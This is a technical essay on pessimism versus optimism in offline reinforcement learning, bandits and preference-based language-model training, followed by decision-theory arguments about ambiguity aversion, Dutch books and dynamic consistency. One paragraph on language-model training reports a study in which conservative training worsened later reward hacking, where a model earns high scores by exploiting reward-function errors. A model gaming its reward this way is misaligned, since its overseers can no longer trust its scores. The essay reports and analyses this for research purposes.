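Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, find a reason for pessimism in the optimizer's curse, which is worse when some arms have far fewer trials than others. Suppose one arm has a true average of 1 and 100 trials, while twenty others have a true average of 0 and one trial each. Rewards from each arm have a standard deviation of 1. A learner that picks the arm with the highest observed average chooses one of the twenty worse arms about 96% of the time, because at least one of their single trials usually comes out above 1. Subtracting a margin of 2/√n from each average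 first, where n is the arm's number of trials, reduces the error rate to about 5%.

### What pessimism guarantees

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show why overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f̂(x) its estimated value, and x* the best option. A learner who picks the option with the highest estimate falls short of the best by at most

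min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + max over x of {f̂(x) − f(x)}.

The first part is small if there is one good option she doesn't badly underestimate, but the second is small only if she doesn't badly overestimate any option.

Buckman and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves through a series of states and a policy specifies what it does in each. Let u(π) be the margin of error on policy π's value, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of the margin that the learner subtracts. With high probability, her shortfall is at most

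min over π of {shortfall of π + (1 + α)·u(π)} + (1 − α)·max over π of u(π).

If we treat the two arms as policies and A is the better one, this is 0.55 for the greedy learner and 0.10 for the fully pessimistic learner. At α = 1 the second part disappears, so the dataset only needs to be informative about one good policy.

This bound never rises with α, because no policy's margin exceeds the largest margin. Buckman and colleagues still say the best α generally lies between the extremes. Both can be true, because a guarantee can keep improving while typical performance gets worse.

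They also argue that greedy learners will usually do about as badly as the bound allows. In most real tasks, they say, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. A policy that looks good after a few trials is therefore probably a bad one with lucky results.

A designer who believes this can be careful without being a pessimist. Suppose she thinks the arms' true averages cluster around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If she treats both as normally distributed, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate for B from 0.65 to 0.39 and her estimate for A only from 0.60 to 0.59. She then takes A because she expects a higher reward from it. If she thought the averages clustered around 0.60, her estimates would be 0.61 for B and 0.60 for A, and she would take B.

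Jin and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an algorithm that works backward from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action and subtracts a penalty, the same quantity that online algorithms add as an exploration bonus. With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the total penalty along the path the best policy would take.

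The proof is short when there is only one step. If the margins hold, the chosen arm's true average is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best arm's lower bound. That bound is at most two margins below the best arm's true average, so the learner loses at most twice that arm's margin, however little she knows about the other arms.

Jin and colleagues mainly assume that the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors and that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act. They don't assume that the data cover every action. The guarantee protects against sampling error, but not against a change in the environment, such as the hospital buying a new scanner. They also prove that, in environments with a certain linear structure, no algorithm can improve on theirs by more than factors that depend on the problem's dimension and number of steps. In that proof,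 however, they divide each shortfall by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, and the choice of divisor matters a great deal.

### Optimists and pessimists with the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules on fixed data from bandits. Each rule picks the arm with the highest value of

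average + α/√n,

where α is positive for an optimist, zero for a greedy learner and negative for a pessimist. Regret here is the expected shortfall from a single choice of arm.

Xiao and colleagues first prove that every possible rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times 1/√m, where m is the number of trials of the least-tried arm. They then consider all values of α between −β and β, where β = √(2 log(k/δ)), k is the number of arms and δ is a small error probability that depends on k and m. Every rule in this range has a worst-case regret of at most

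12·√(log(k/δ)/m).

As data accumulate, the two bounds shrink at the same rate apart from a logarithmic factor, so all the rules are minimax optimal in this sense. The pessimist does worst by passing over a little-tried arm that is better than it looks, and the optimist by choosing one that is worse, but either mistake can cause regret of roughly the least-tried arm's margin. The result is about rates, since with two arms the upper bound is uninformative until each has about 200 trials. Still, it means a designer who cares about the largest regret has no reason to prefer pessimism to optimism on fixed data. Gotoh and colleagues' best-case stock orders had already suggested that optimism can work on such data.

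The rules do differ on particular problems. LCB, the pessimistic rule, does well if the data include many trials of at least one good arm. UCB, the optimistic rule, does well if the data include many trials of every arm that is worse than some good one, because it can then rule out the bad arms. In simulations with 100 arms, LCB did best when most trials were of a good arm, and UCB did best when few were.

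The pessimist's condition is easier to meet. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have plentiful data, Xiao and colleagues' regret bound is lower for LCB than for UCB with probability at least 99.6%. With two arms, that figure is only 50%. This is a good practical argument for pessimism when there are many arms, but it relies on a probability distribution over datasets, and someone who maximizes expected reward could accept it.

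Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best on every problem, even if the comparison includes only minimax-optimal rules. A rule that leans toward one of two arms does very well when that arm is better. Any single rule must do much worse on some problem than a rule that leans toward the better arm, and the ratio of their regrets can grow without limit as data accumulate.

Pessimism is better only under a third criterion, which divides regret by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's true average when we already know which arm is best. The pessimistic rule, LCB, keeps this ratio below a constant times √(log N), where N is the total number of trials. Under the optimistic rule, UCB, and under greedy rules, the ratio exceeds any constant multiple of √(log N) on some sequences of datasets.

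The difficulty is roughly proportional to the best arm's margin, which is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B. A regret of 0.20 therefore counts ten times as much when A is the best arm as when B is. The criterion favors pessimists because it gives little weight to failing to find a good arm that the data barely cover. That may be a fair way to grade a statistician, who can't be blamed for missing data. But a patient who gets the worse treatment loses the same amount whether or not doctors had tested the better one.

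### One attitude for both kinds of data

A Bayesian can behave cautiously offline and adventurously online without changing her attitude. Suppose that, after B's four trials, a designer thinks its true average is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.80, and she is sure that A's is 0.60. If she has to choose once, she takes A, because B's expected reward is only 0.55. If she has 100 rounds and can learn as she goes, she can try B 20 times, which is almost always enough to tell 0.30 from 0.80. Compared with always choosing A, she loses 6 if B's average is 0.30 and gains 20 if it is 0.80, for an expected gain of 7. Both choices maximize expected reward under the same prior, although the first looks pessimistic and the second optimistic.

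An agent trained on a fixed dataset can sometimes keep learning from what it observes when it acts. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, average such an agent's reward over the environments that fit the data, weighted by their probabilities. In general, the policy with the highest average adapts to what the agent sees, and the best policy that depends only on the current state can do far worse.

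In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and an image indicates which one is open. If the agent misreads the image, it will keep trying the same locked door if its policy is fixed, but will try another if its policy is adaptive. Pessimism doesn't help an agent with a fixed policy, because the agent hasn't moved and its policy selects the same door as before.

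*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) calls this average neutral toward ambiguity, unlike the worst-case objective. Its first example has two arms and a dataset that covers only one, whose true average reward is 0.5. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always picks the familiar arm. Without a penalty, it briefly tries the other arm when it begins to act. It then earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the other arm is worse, and clearly more if that arm is better.

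The evidence from larger tasks is mixed. The NEUBAY algorithm had the best average score on 7 of 33 robot-control datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. On a standard set of walking and running tasks it scored 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. In mazes it scored 28.8 against 64.9. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behavior and on 5 of the 7 with better behavior and moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 with little variety.

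Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. A small penalty made almost no difference to the average score on the walking and running tasks, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Some of the value of pessimism is technical, because it offsets learned estimates that tend to be too high for actions the data don't cover. NEUBAY limits this problem by simulating many steps ahead, often 64 to 512. Like its rivals, it has settings that the researchers tuned for each dataset in the real environment, which a designer with only old data could not do.

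The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that pessimism has another drawback if an agent will keep learning after deployment. Actions that offline training makes almost impossible may be hard to recover later, even if they turn out to be good. The paper accepts that high-stakes uses may still call for some conservatism. Before choosing between optimism and pessimism, a designer should therefore ask whether the training data are fixed and whether anyone will be able to correct the agent's mistakes after training.

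### Both attitudes in language-model training

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function that scores the preferred answers higher. They then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Some developers have only a fixed set of comparisons, while others keep asking annotators to compare the model's latest answers.

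Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use nearly the same objective in both situations. They choose the reward function r that minimizes

misfit(r) − s·α·J*(r).

Misfit measures how poorly r explains the recorded comparisons, and J*(r) is the highest score any model could achieve if r were correct, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The number α is positive, and s is +1 online and −1 offline.

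Suppose two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, but one gives an unusual kind of answer a very high score. Online, the method selects that function, so the model produces such answers and annotators judge them. Offline, it selects the other function. Selecting a function this way avoids computing confidence intervals, which is extremely difficult for large neural networks. Mei and colleagues prove guarantees for both versions and report better results than earlier methods on summarization and multiple-choice questions.

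A model that stays close to its reference may need neither optimism nor pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that using the current estimates without adjustment is enough in both settings. Let η be the inverse of the penalty's strength. For any reward function between 0 and 1, the best model changes the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor of at most e^η. Every answer that the reference model can give therefore keeps a positive probability, and the model keeps exploring without a bonus. But the online regret bound also contains the factor e^η, which is about 2.7 for η = 1 and 22,000 for η = 10. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) removes this exponential factor by using both a pessimistic term, which stabilizes training, and a deliberate search for answers that the data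 cover poorly.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training worsened later reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward function. Conservative training had narrowed the model's answers to a region where the reward function had few examples and its scores were unreliable. The model later trained online, but with a learned reward function instead of human judges. The usual argument for online optimism doesn't apply here, because new answers can't correct a mistaken score unless someone checks them.

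### Tool or taste

A person who dislikes unknown odds would presumably dislike them whether or not she can collect more data. A designer who adds the margin online (s = +1) and subtracts it offline (s = −1) therefore seems to be using pessimism as a tool, not expressing a dislike of unknown odds.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because she might dislike unknown odds and explore to make them known. And it isn't evidence about a designer who has only worked with fixed data. Xiao and colleagues note that people whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms should be pessimistic, but those axioms also apply to online learning. Someone who judged B by its lowest possible average would not try it there either.

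Even if pessimism is a tool, the designer needs a reason for the criterion used to justify it. Buckman and colleagues compare algorithms by their worst-case performance, and so do Jin and colleagues after dividing by uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues show that pessimism is no better than optimism when algorithms are judged only by their largest regret. They wrote in 2021 that pessimism still lacked a purely statistical justification from decision theory. They offered a weighted criterion to describe when pessimism is beneficial, but they didn't show that anyone should adopt those weights.

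A designer may believe that most untested options are bad, or that the people who collected the data probably favored good ones. Either belief supplies the missing reason, and she can then maximize expected reward, using LCB as a convenient approximation. She may instead have to certify a minimum. If a regulator requires evidence that a treatment's average benefit is at least 0.50, only A qualifies, because its lower bound is 0.55.

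Suppose neither reason applies. She has one choice to make and no minimum to certify, and after considering everything she knows about untested arms, she expects 0.62 from B and 0.60 from A. If she still chooses A, she gives up an expected 0.02 per use to avoid unknown odds, and the fixed dataset doesn't explain that choice.

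## Test for sure loss

A designer who accepts that tradeoff is averse to ambiguity and has to answer the critics of ambiguity aversion. They argue that others can exploit her by offering bets that she would accept one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book and its result a sure loss.

### The Dutch-book argument

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. Suppose each color has a ticket that pays 1 if someone draws a ball of that color, and the designer thinks the chance of red is between 1/4 and 5/12. Under maxmin expected utility, she will pay at most 0.33 for the black ticket and 0.25 each for the red and yellow tickets. If she is also willing to sell at those prices, a bookmaker can buy all three from her for 0.83. Whichever color comes up, she pays out 1 and loses 0.17.

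Anyone whose prices violate the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, given four assumptions that Bradley (2012) sets out in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*. Two are hard to dispute: the bettor prefers a bet that always pays more, and her preferences are transitive. Another is that she will take one side or the other of any bet, so that a single fair price serves for both buying and selling. The last is that she values bets one by one, so that if she prefers each bet in one set to its counterpart in another, she must prefer the whole set.

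Bradley rejects the assumption that a person must have a single price at which she would either buy or sell a bet. Someone who won't pay 0.30 for the red ticket should be happy to sell it at that price if she has evidence that red balls are scarce. But if she simply knows little about the red balls, she has no reason to buy or sell at 0.30.

Maxmin expected utility also conflicts with valuing bets one by one. The designer won't pay 0.30 for either the red ticket or the yellow ticket alone, but she will pay 0.60 for the two together, because one of them will win with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of red to yellow.

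### Lower and upper prices

In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned the assumption that a person has a single price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket, and Peter Walley built a theory of inference without it in a 1991 book. Her lower price is the most she would pay for the ticket, and her upper price is the least she would sell it for. For a maxmin agent, these are the ticket's lowest and highest expected payoffs over her set of distributions. *Imprecise Probability I*, an online essay, compares the gap between them to a trader's bid-ask spread.

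| Ticket | Lower price (buys) | Upper price (sells) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.83 | 1.17 |

If she buys all three tickets, she pays 0.83 and receives 1. If she sells them, she takes in 1.17 and pays out 1.

No other combination can produce a sure loss in a single round of betting. For any distribution P in her set, she buys each ticket for no more than its expected payoff under P and sells each for no less, so her total expected gain under P is at least zero. But a set of trades that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain under every distribution. The proof assumes that her utility is linear in money and that she learns nothing between trades.

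The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that buying prices meet Walley's conditions for coherence exactly when they are the lowest expected payoffs over some set of distributions. The betting argument therefore leads to a single probability distribution if each bet has one price for both buying and selling, but to a set of distributions if the two prices can differ.

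She loses this protection if she has to take a side in every bet. Suppose she knows nothing about a race between three horses, so her set contains every distribution. Someone offers a ticket on each horse that pays 1 if the horse wins, and she must either buy or sell each ticket at 0.49. If she considers the tickets one at a time, she buys each one, because she could lose at most 0.49 by buying and 0.51 by selling. She pays 1.47 for all three and receives 1, so she loses 0.47 whichever horse wins. If she had considered them together, she would have sold all three and gained 0.47.

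Bradley accepts that someone who has to trade in both directions must obey the laws of probability or be open to a Dutch book. He replies that forced choices are a poor guide to what a person believes. That may protect her beliefs from criticism, but a designer whose system has to trade this way still loses the money.

### Elga's two bets

An agent who is free to refuse bets may still turn down a sure gain. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems reasonable to have no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Suppose an agent's probability for some event H is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers her Bet A and then Bet B.

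| | If H happens | If it doesn't | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, and she learns nothing about H between them. If she judges each bet on its own by its lowest expected gain, she refuses both and forgoes a certain gain of 5. Someone with a single probability for H would never refuse both, because she accepts Bet A if that probability is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4. Elga thinks refusing both is plainly irrational and concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

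Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maxmin agent who looks ahead will not refuse both bets. If she has accepted Bet A, she will accept Bet B, because accepting it guarantees her 5 while refusing it leaves her with a lowest expected gain of −5. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too. When she decides about Bet A, she is therefore choosing between a certain 5 and nothing, so she accepts Bet A. Chandler proves that a maxmin agent takes at least one of the bets whatever her interval. The proof assumes she is certain that she will choose rationally later, that her beliefs about H won't change and that she will remember her first choice. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not work against maxmin.

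Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise probabilities can look ahead like this. Such a person might buy a ticket on rain in London years from now at 0.45 on a whim, then refuse the same ticket five minutes later on the same evidence. If she can't predict what she will do about Bet B, she can't treat Bet A as half of a package. This is a serious problem for the reply as a description of people, but less so for software. A program that computes a minimum over a fixed set gives the same answer every time, so its later choices can be computed in advance. The program still has to take the later bet into account, because a model that evaluates each bet separately will refuse both.

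Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, they think a decision rule may permit refusing both bets as long as it doesn't require refusing them. They add that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Their reply may be enough to defend a person's beliefs, but it doesn't help a designer much, because her program has to do something. If the rule permits several choices, she has every reason to make the program accept both bets and take the 5.

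### Judging the sequence as a plan

An agent could also secure the 5 by evaluating whole plans. She could choose any plan that is best under at least one distribution in her set and then stick to it. Refusing both bets is never such a plan, because accepting both is always better by 5. Elga objects that someone who has refused Bet A would then have to accept Bet B, although she could have refused Bet B if nobody had offered her Bet A. The money at stake in Bet B is the same in both cases, and by assumption she cares only about money.

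Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, avoids this objection with a rule under which the agent considers her future choices but ignores her past ones. The rule requires her to accept Bet A, because accepting it guarantees that she won't refuse both bets, while refusing it leaves that possibility open. She doesn't have to predict her later choice, so the rule also avoids Mahtani's objection. But Sud finds a more elaborate series of bets that is harder to handle and concludes that the rule works only in a limited range of cases.

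*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) shows that Sud's rule and two others, from the philosophers Sarah Moss and Susanna Rinard, can't accommodate the common Ellsberg preferences when someone faces the two choices one after the other, each for a separate draw with the first ball put back. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use these rules to defend ambiguity aversion. The rules prevent a person from refusing both of Elga's bets by requiring a sequence of choices to make sense under a single distribution, but no single distribution gives a strict preference for both of the common Ellsberg choices. (Moss allows a person to switch distributions between choices, but only rarely.) Someone who follows maxmin expected utility and looks ahead can make the Ellsberg choices and will also take both of Elga's bets.

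### Keeping account of outstanding bets

The author of *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* describes a method for making Ellsberg's choices without being open to exploitation. Its user considers two distributions. Black has probability 1/3 in both, while red and yellow have 4/9 and 2/9 in one and 2/9 and 4/9 in the other. For tickets that pay 9, she buys red or yellow at 2 and sells at 4, and she trades black at 3 in either direction. (The essay uses other colors.)

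Her prices change with what she already holds. Once she owns a red ticket, she will pay up to 4 for a yellow one, because the two together are worth 6 under both distributions. The essay compares the tickets to boots. Someone who owns an unmatched left boot will pay more than usual for a right one, and nobody can exploit that to make money from her.

She also has to take into account how she got a ticket. Suppose she has one that pays 9 on red if a coin lands heads and 9 on yellow if it lands tails. Its expected payoff is 3 under both distributions. If the coin lands heads, she has an ordinary red ticket, whose lowest expected payoff is 2. If she ignored how she got it, she would pay 0.50 to exchange it for a new coin-toss ticket, and she would pay again after each toss. This is a money pump, a series of trades that a person willingly makes while getting steadily poorer. The method prevents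 it because she takes into account that the coin could have given her a yellow ticket, so she still values her ticket at 3 and keeps it.

One commenter objects that resisting money pumps shows only that the method is consistent, not that it is correct. A person who is sure that a fair coin has a 90% chance of heads is also consistent, so nobody can arrange a sure loss against her, but she will pay up to 0.90 for a ticket worth 0.50.

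It is harder to say whether the method makes a similar mistake. With a 31st black ball in the urn, the bet on red or yellow wins with probability 60/91, while the bet on black or yellow wins with probability 61/91 if red and yellow are equally common. The essay's author would still choose the first bet and, by that calculation, give up about 0.10 in expected value on a ticket that pays 9. The author replies that the calculation assumes the probabilities in dispute. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but not a reason to adopt the method.

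Another commenter offers the red and yellow tickets at 2.50 each and then the black one at 3.01. The three tickets together cost 8.01 and pay 9, but a person who uses the method and expects no further offers refuses each one. The author answers that nobody should blame her for passing up a left boot when she doesn't know that a right boot will be for sale tomorrow. That is reasonable, but someone who gives every color a probability of 1/3 would buy the red and yellow tickets without knowing that another offer was coming. The method protects its user from sure losses, but she can still miss gains that depend on later offers.

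### Prices from trained models

Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a system buys and sells tickets at those probabilities, nobody can arrange a sure loss against it on that question, even if its designer used a worst-case objective. Worst-case training may push the probabilities away from the true frequencies, and the system will then lose money on average, but its probabilities will still be coherent.

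Problems can arise when a system combines several models. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.4 and 0.6. A farmer loses 1 if the day is dry, and a festival loses 1 if it rains. Each pays for a forecasting model, and each model's designer minimizes the worst-case sum of the client's loss and the squared error of the forecast. If p is the chance of rain and r is the farmer's forecast, the expected sum is

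(1 − p) + p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = 1 − 2pr + r².

For any positive r, the worst case is p = 0.4, so the best forecast is r = 0.4. By the same reasoning, the festival's model gives dry weather a probability of 0.4.

Each model is coherent because its probabilities sum to 1. The farmer's model gives 0.4 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather, and the festival's gives 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to dry weather. But suppose a company sells tickets that pay 1 if the named weather occurs, taking its price for rain from the farmer's model and its price for dry weather from the festival's. A customer who buys one of each pays 0.8 and receives 1 whatever the weather, so the company loses 0.2. It loses because it sells each ticket at the lower of the two models' probabilities. If it had bought tickets at those prices, it would have gained 0.2 on each pair. When selling, it could avoid a sure loss by charging the higher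 probability, 0.6, for each ticket.

Models trained by ERM on different samples can also give probabilities that don't add up to 1, but those gaps can go in either direction and usually shrink as the samples grow. The gap between the two weather models always favors the customer and stays at 0.2 unless the ambiguity set changes.

Using separate models can also make a company forgo a sure gain. Suppose two divisions of an energy company each use a model that approves contracts by their lowest expected profit. One division is offered Bet A and the other Bet B, where H is a cold winter. Both refuse, and the company forgoes 5. Chandler's reply doesn't help, because neither model has information about the other division's offer. The company could avoid this by applying the worst case to its total profit, since the two contracts together earn 5 whatever the chance of a cold winter. The two separate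 worst cases add up to −12.5 because they are calculated using different chances.

### When the argument has force

The hospital's classifier labels scans and doesn't buy or sell anything. The hospital chose it once, from a short list, and nobody can build a Dutch book from that choice. A designer in this position doesn't need to worry about sure loss, even if she is averse to ambiguity.

The argument has force against a system that must buy and sell at the same price, or that takes its prices from models trained for different tasks. The cost of the fault depends on who deals with the system. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) lists possible defenses of exploitable decision rules, including that the damaging sequences are rare and that a rule may make up for them elsewhere. This is plausible if offers arrive by chance, but much less so if customers can see the prices and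 come back. One pair of weather tickets costs the company 0.2, but a customer who buys a thousand pairs a day costs it 200 a day until someone corrects the prices.

The company could have found the fault before it opened. Exactly one of the two weather tickets must pay 1, so the company's selling prices should total at least 1 and its buying prices at most 1, but its selling prices totaled 0.8.

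## Test plans over time for consistency

The proof that a maxmin agent avoids sure loss assumed that she learns nothing between trades. If she learns something partway through, she may abandon a plan that she judged best at the start. Critics of ambiguity aversion take this as a sign that her original preference was a mistake. A trained agent that replans as it acts over many steps can have the same problem.

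### A plan that changes halfway

Suppose someone who follows maxmin expected utility can have a free ticket that pays 10 if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn (30 black, 60 red or yellow) is black or yellow. For 0.10 she can instead have a flexible ticket that pays 10 on yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the seller tells her so, and she then chooses whether the ticket pays 10 on black or on red.

As before, she values a bet on black or yellow at 3.33 and a bet on red or yellow at 6.67, or 6.57 after the fee. She buys the flexible ticket and plans to choose red.

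Then she hears that the ball isn't yellow. She applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in her set, and the chance of black now ranges from 1/3 (if all sixty other balls are red) to 1 (if none are). Her lowest expected payoff is 3.33 from black and 0 from red, so she chooses black.

| | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ticket | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Flexible ticket, choosing red (her plan) | −0.10 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
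| Flexible ticket, choosing black (what she does) | 9.90 | −0.10 | 9.90 |

Whatever the color, she ends up with 0.10 less than the free ticket would have given her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who use a version of this example, think she should be very embarrassed. Milder caution doesn't prevent the switch. If she thinks the chance of red is between 1/4 and 5/12, then after the news black is worth 4.44 and red 4.29, so she chooses black.

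### Two properties that conflict

Dynamic consistency means sticking to the plan one judged best at the start. Consequentialism means basing each choice only on what can still happen. The buyer of the flexible ticket satisfied consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency.

No other updating rule could have preserved both consequentialism and her plans. Suppose another version of her ticket pays nothing on yellow. Someone with the common Ellsberg preferences plans to choose black if yellow pays nothing and red if yellow pays 10. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, both tickets offer the same choice. By consequentialism she must choose the same color in both cases, so she has to break one of her plans.

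People who maximize expected utility have no such conflict. Siniscalchi notes in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the two properties together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle plus his rule for updating. Ellsberg's subjects violate the sure-thing principle, so anyone who defends their choices has to give up at least part of one property.

An agent can still avoid the dominated outcome by looking ahead, as she could with Elga's two bets. She foresees that she will choose black, which makes the flexible ticket worth only 3.23, so she takes the free one. But she then has a guarantee of 3.33, when she could have had 6.57 if she had been able to bind herself to red. (She might even prefer not to hear the news, which is a separate objection.)

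### The sunk-cost example

She could instead stick to her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this leads to a mistake economists warn students about. Suppose she will bet on black or red and can first pay a fee to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10. After deciding about the fee, she learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, she picks a color.

If the fee is 3, paying it and planning to bet on red is worth 3.67, while not paying and planning to bet on black is worth 3.33, so she pays. If the fee is 3.50, paying is worth only 3.17, so she doesn't pay.

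Now suppose the ball isn't yellow. Whether or not she paid the fee, she is choosing between 10 on black and 10 on red, and she can't get the fee back. But if she sticks to her plan, she bets on red if she paid and on black if she didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that she is basing her choice on an irrelevant sunk cost.

Siniscalchi replies that the fee has no direct effect on her later choice. It only determines which plan is best at the start, and the same difference would appear if the fee were zero and someone else decided whether yellow would pay. He is right about the fee, but a similar complaint remains, because her choice between black and red depends on a prize that she can no longer win.

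### Giving up one property

Siniscalchi argues that these examples reveal a trade-off rather than an absurdity. A theorist can keep any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and unrestricted attitudes toward ambiguity, or keep all three in part. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and has the agent look ahead. He agrees that it is irrational to end up with a dominated outcome by failing to look ahead, but he thinks the other objections express Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own tastes.

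They would answer that a person can change her tastes once she sees where they lead. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes is guarding against an urge he can't reason away, but in their view an ambiguity-averse person who wants to bind herself is only guarding against her own model of the world. Siniscalchi sees no useful difference between the two cases. The ambiguity-averse person could drop her model if she disliked the choices it led to, and if she has thought it over and kept it, a theorist should accept her preferences.

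This defense may work for a person, but it doesn't work for software, because a program has no urges and its designer can write it to follow its original plan. If she instead has it recompute the worst case after each observation, and it gets 3.33 when it could have guaranteed 6.57, her design caused the loss.

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. When their decision maker learns something new, she keeps only some of her distributions, selected so that her original plan still looks best. Her updated beliefs therefore depend on that plan and on the alternatives she had.

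She can't always avoid this by settling on one compromise belief. In the urn with red between 1/4 and 5/12, she could carry out both plans if she gave black and red equal chances after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. But Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option, which pays about 5.28 if the ball is black or red. It doesn't change the best plan in either case. She now needs to give black a chance of at least 19/36 to carry out the plan to choose black, and at most 17/36 to carry out the plan to choose red.

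Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity is supposed to reflect what a person knows. Suppose she also knows that the urn holds at most 30 red balls, and she hears that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow would have paid nothing, she planned to choose black. One of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules then has her keep every distribution, so the chance of black is anywhere from 1/2 to 1. If yellow would have paid the full prize and she planned to choose red, she has to discard every distribution except the one with equal numbers of each color, which leaves her with no ambiguity even though the urn and the news are the same.

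That is a serious problem if the distributions represent beliefs, but it matters less for a program, which can store its plan and follow it without revising any beliefs. The method for resisting money pumps similarly gave up consequentialism, because its user valued a ticket partly by how a past coin toss could have landed. A policy also follows its original plan if a designer trains it once, on its worst case over whole episodes, and then runs it unchanged. The risk of reversal comes from retraining or replanning midway.

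### Contingencies that the agent plans for

In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill (2013) thinks critics apply dynamic consistency to the wrong plans. He imagines an investor in a company that is testing its only drug. She has solid evidence that the drug has a one-third chance of regular performance, but she doesn't know how the remaining probability divides between good and bad. Regular performance corresponds to black in the urn, good to red and bad to yellow. With Ellsberg's preferences, she would rather have an asset that pays 10 if performance is good or bad than one that pays 10 if it is regular or bad.

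The critics assume she expects the company to announce whether performance is bad, and nothing else. But she may think the company could also stay silent, in which case she has to plan for silence too. If she hears "not bad", she prefers to bet on regular performance, and if she hears nothing, she still prefers the asset that pays on good or bad. Because these later preferences differ, dynamic consistency doesn't determine which asset she should prefer at the start.

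In Hill's numerical example of such an investor, silence has a probability of 2/3, and an announcement of bad performance has a probability between 1/12 and 1/6. At the start, her lowest expected payoff is 5.28 from the good-or-bad asset and 3.89 from the regular-or-bad one, so she has Ellsberg's preference without being inconsistent. But the chance of regular performance ranges from 0.28 to 0.47 across her set of probabilities, even though she had solid evidence that it was one third.

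Hill's reply also depends on the decision maker being unsure what she will hear. He proves that if she is certain the company will announce only whether performance is bad, dynamic consistency restricts her set of probabilities to a special form, which rules out Ellsberg's preferences. This case is the relevant one for designers of software agents, who usually specify what the agent will observe at each step.

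### Rectangular sets

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) calls this form rectangularity. Any distribution over two stages consists of probabilities for the first stage and conditional probabilities for the second. A set of distributions is rectangular if combining the first-stage probabilities of any member with conditional probabilities from other members always gives a distribution in the set.

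Whether the urn's set of distributions is rectangular depends on what a person learns first. Suppose she first learns whether the ball is black. The chance of black is 1/3 in every distribution, and if the ball isn't black, the chance that it is red can be anything from 0 to 1. Combining 1/3 with any of these chances gives the distribution for an urn with 30 black balls and some division of the other 60, so the set is rectangular.

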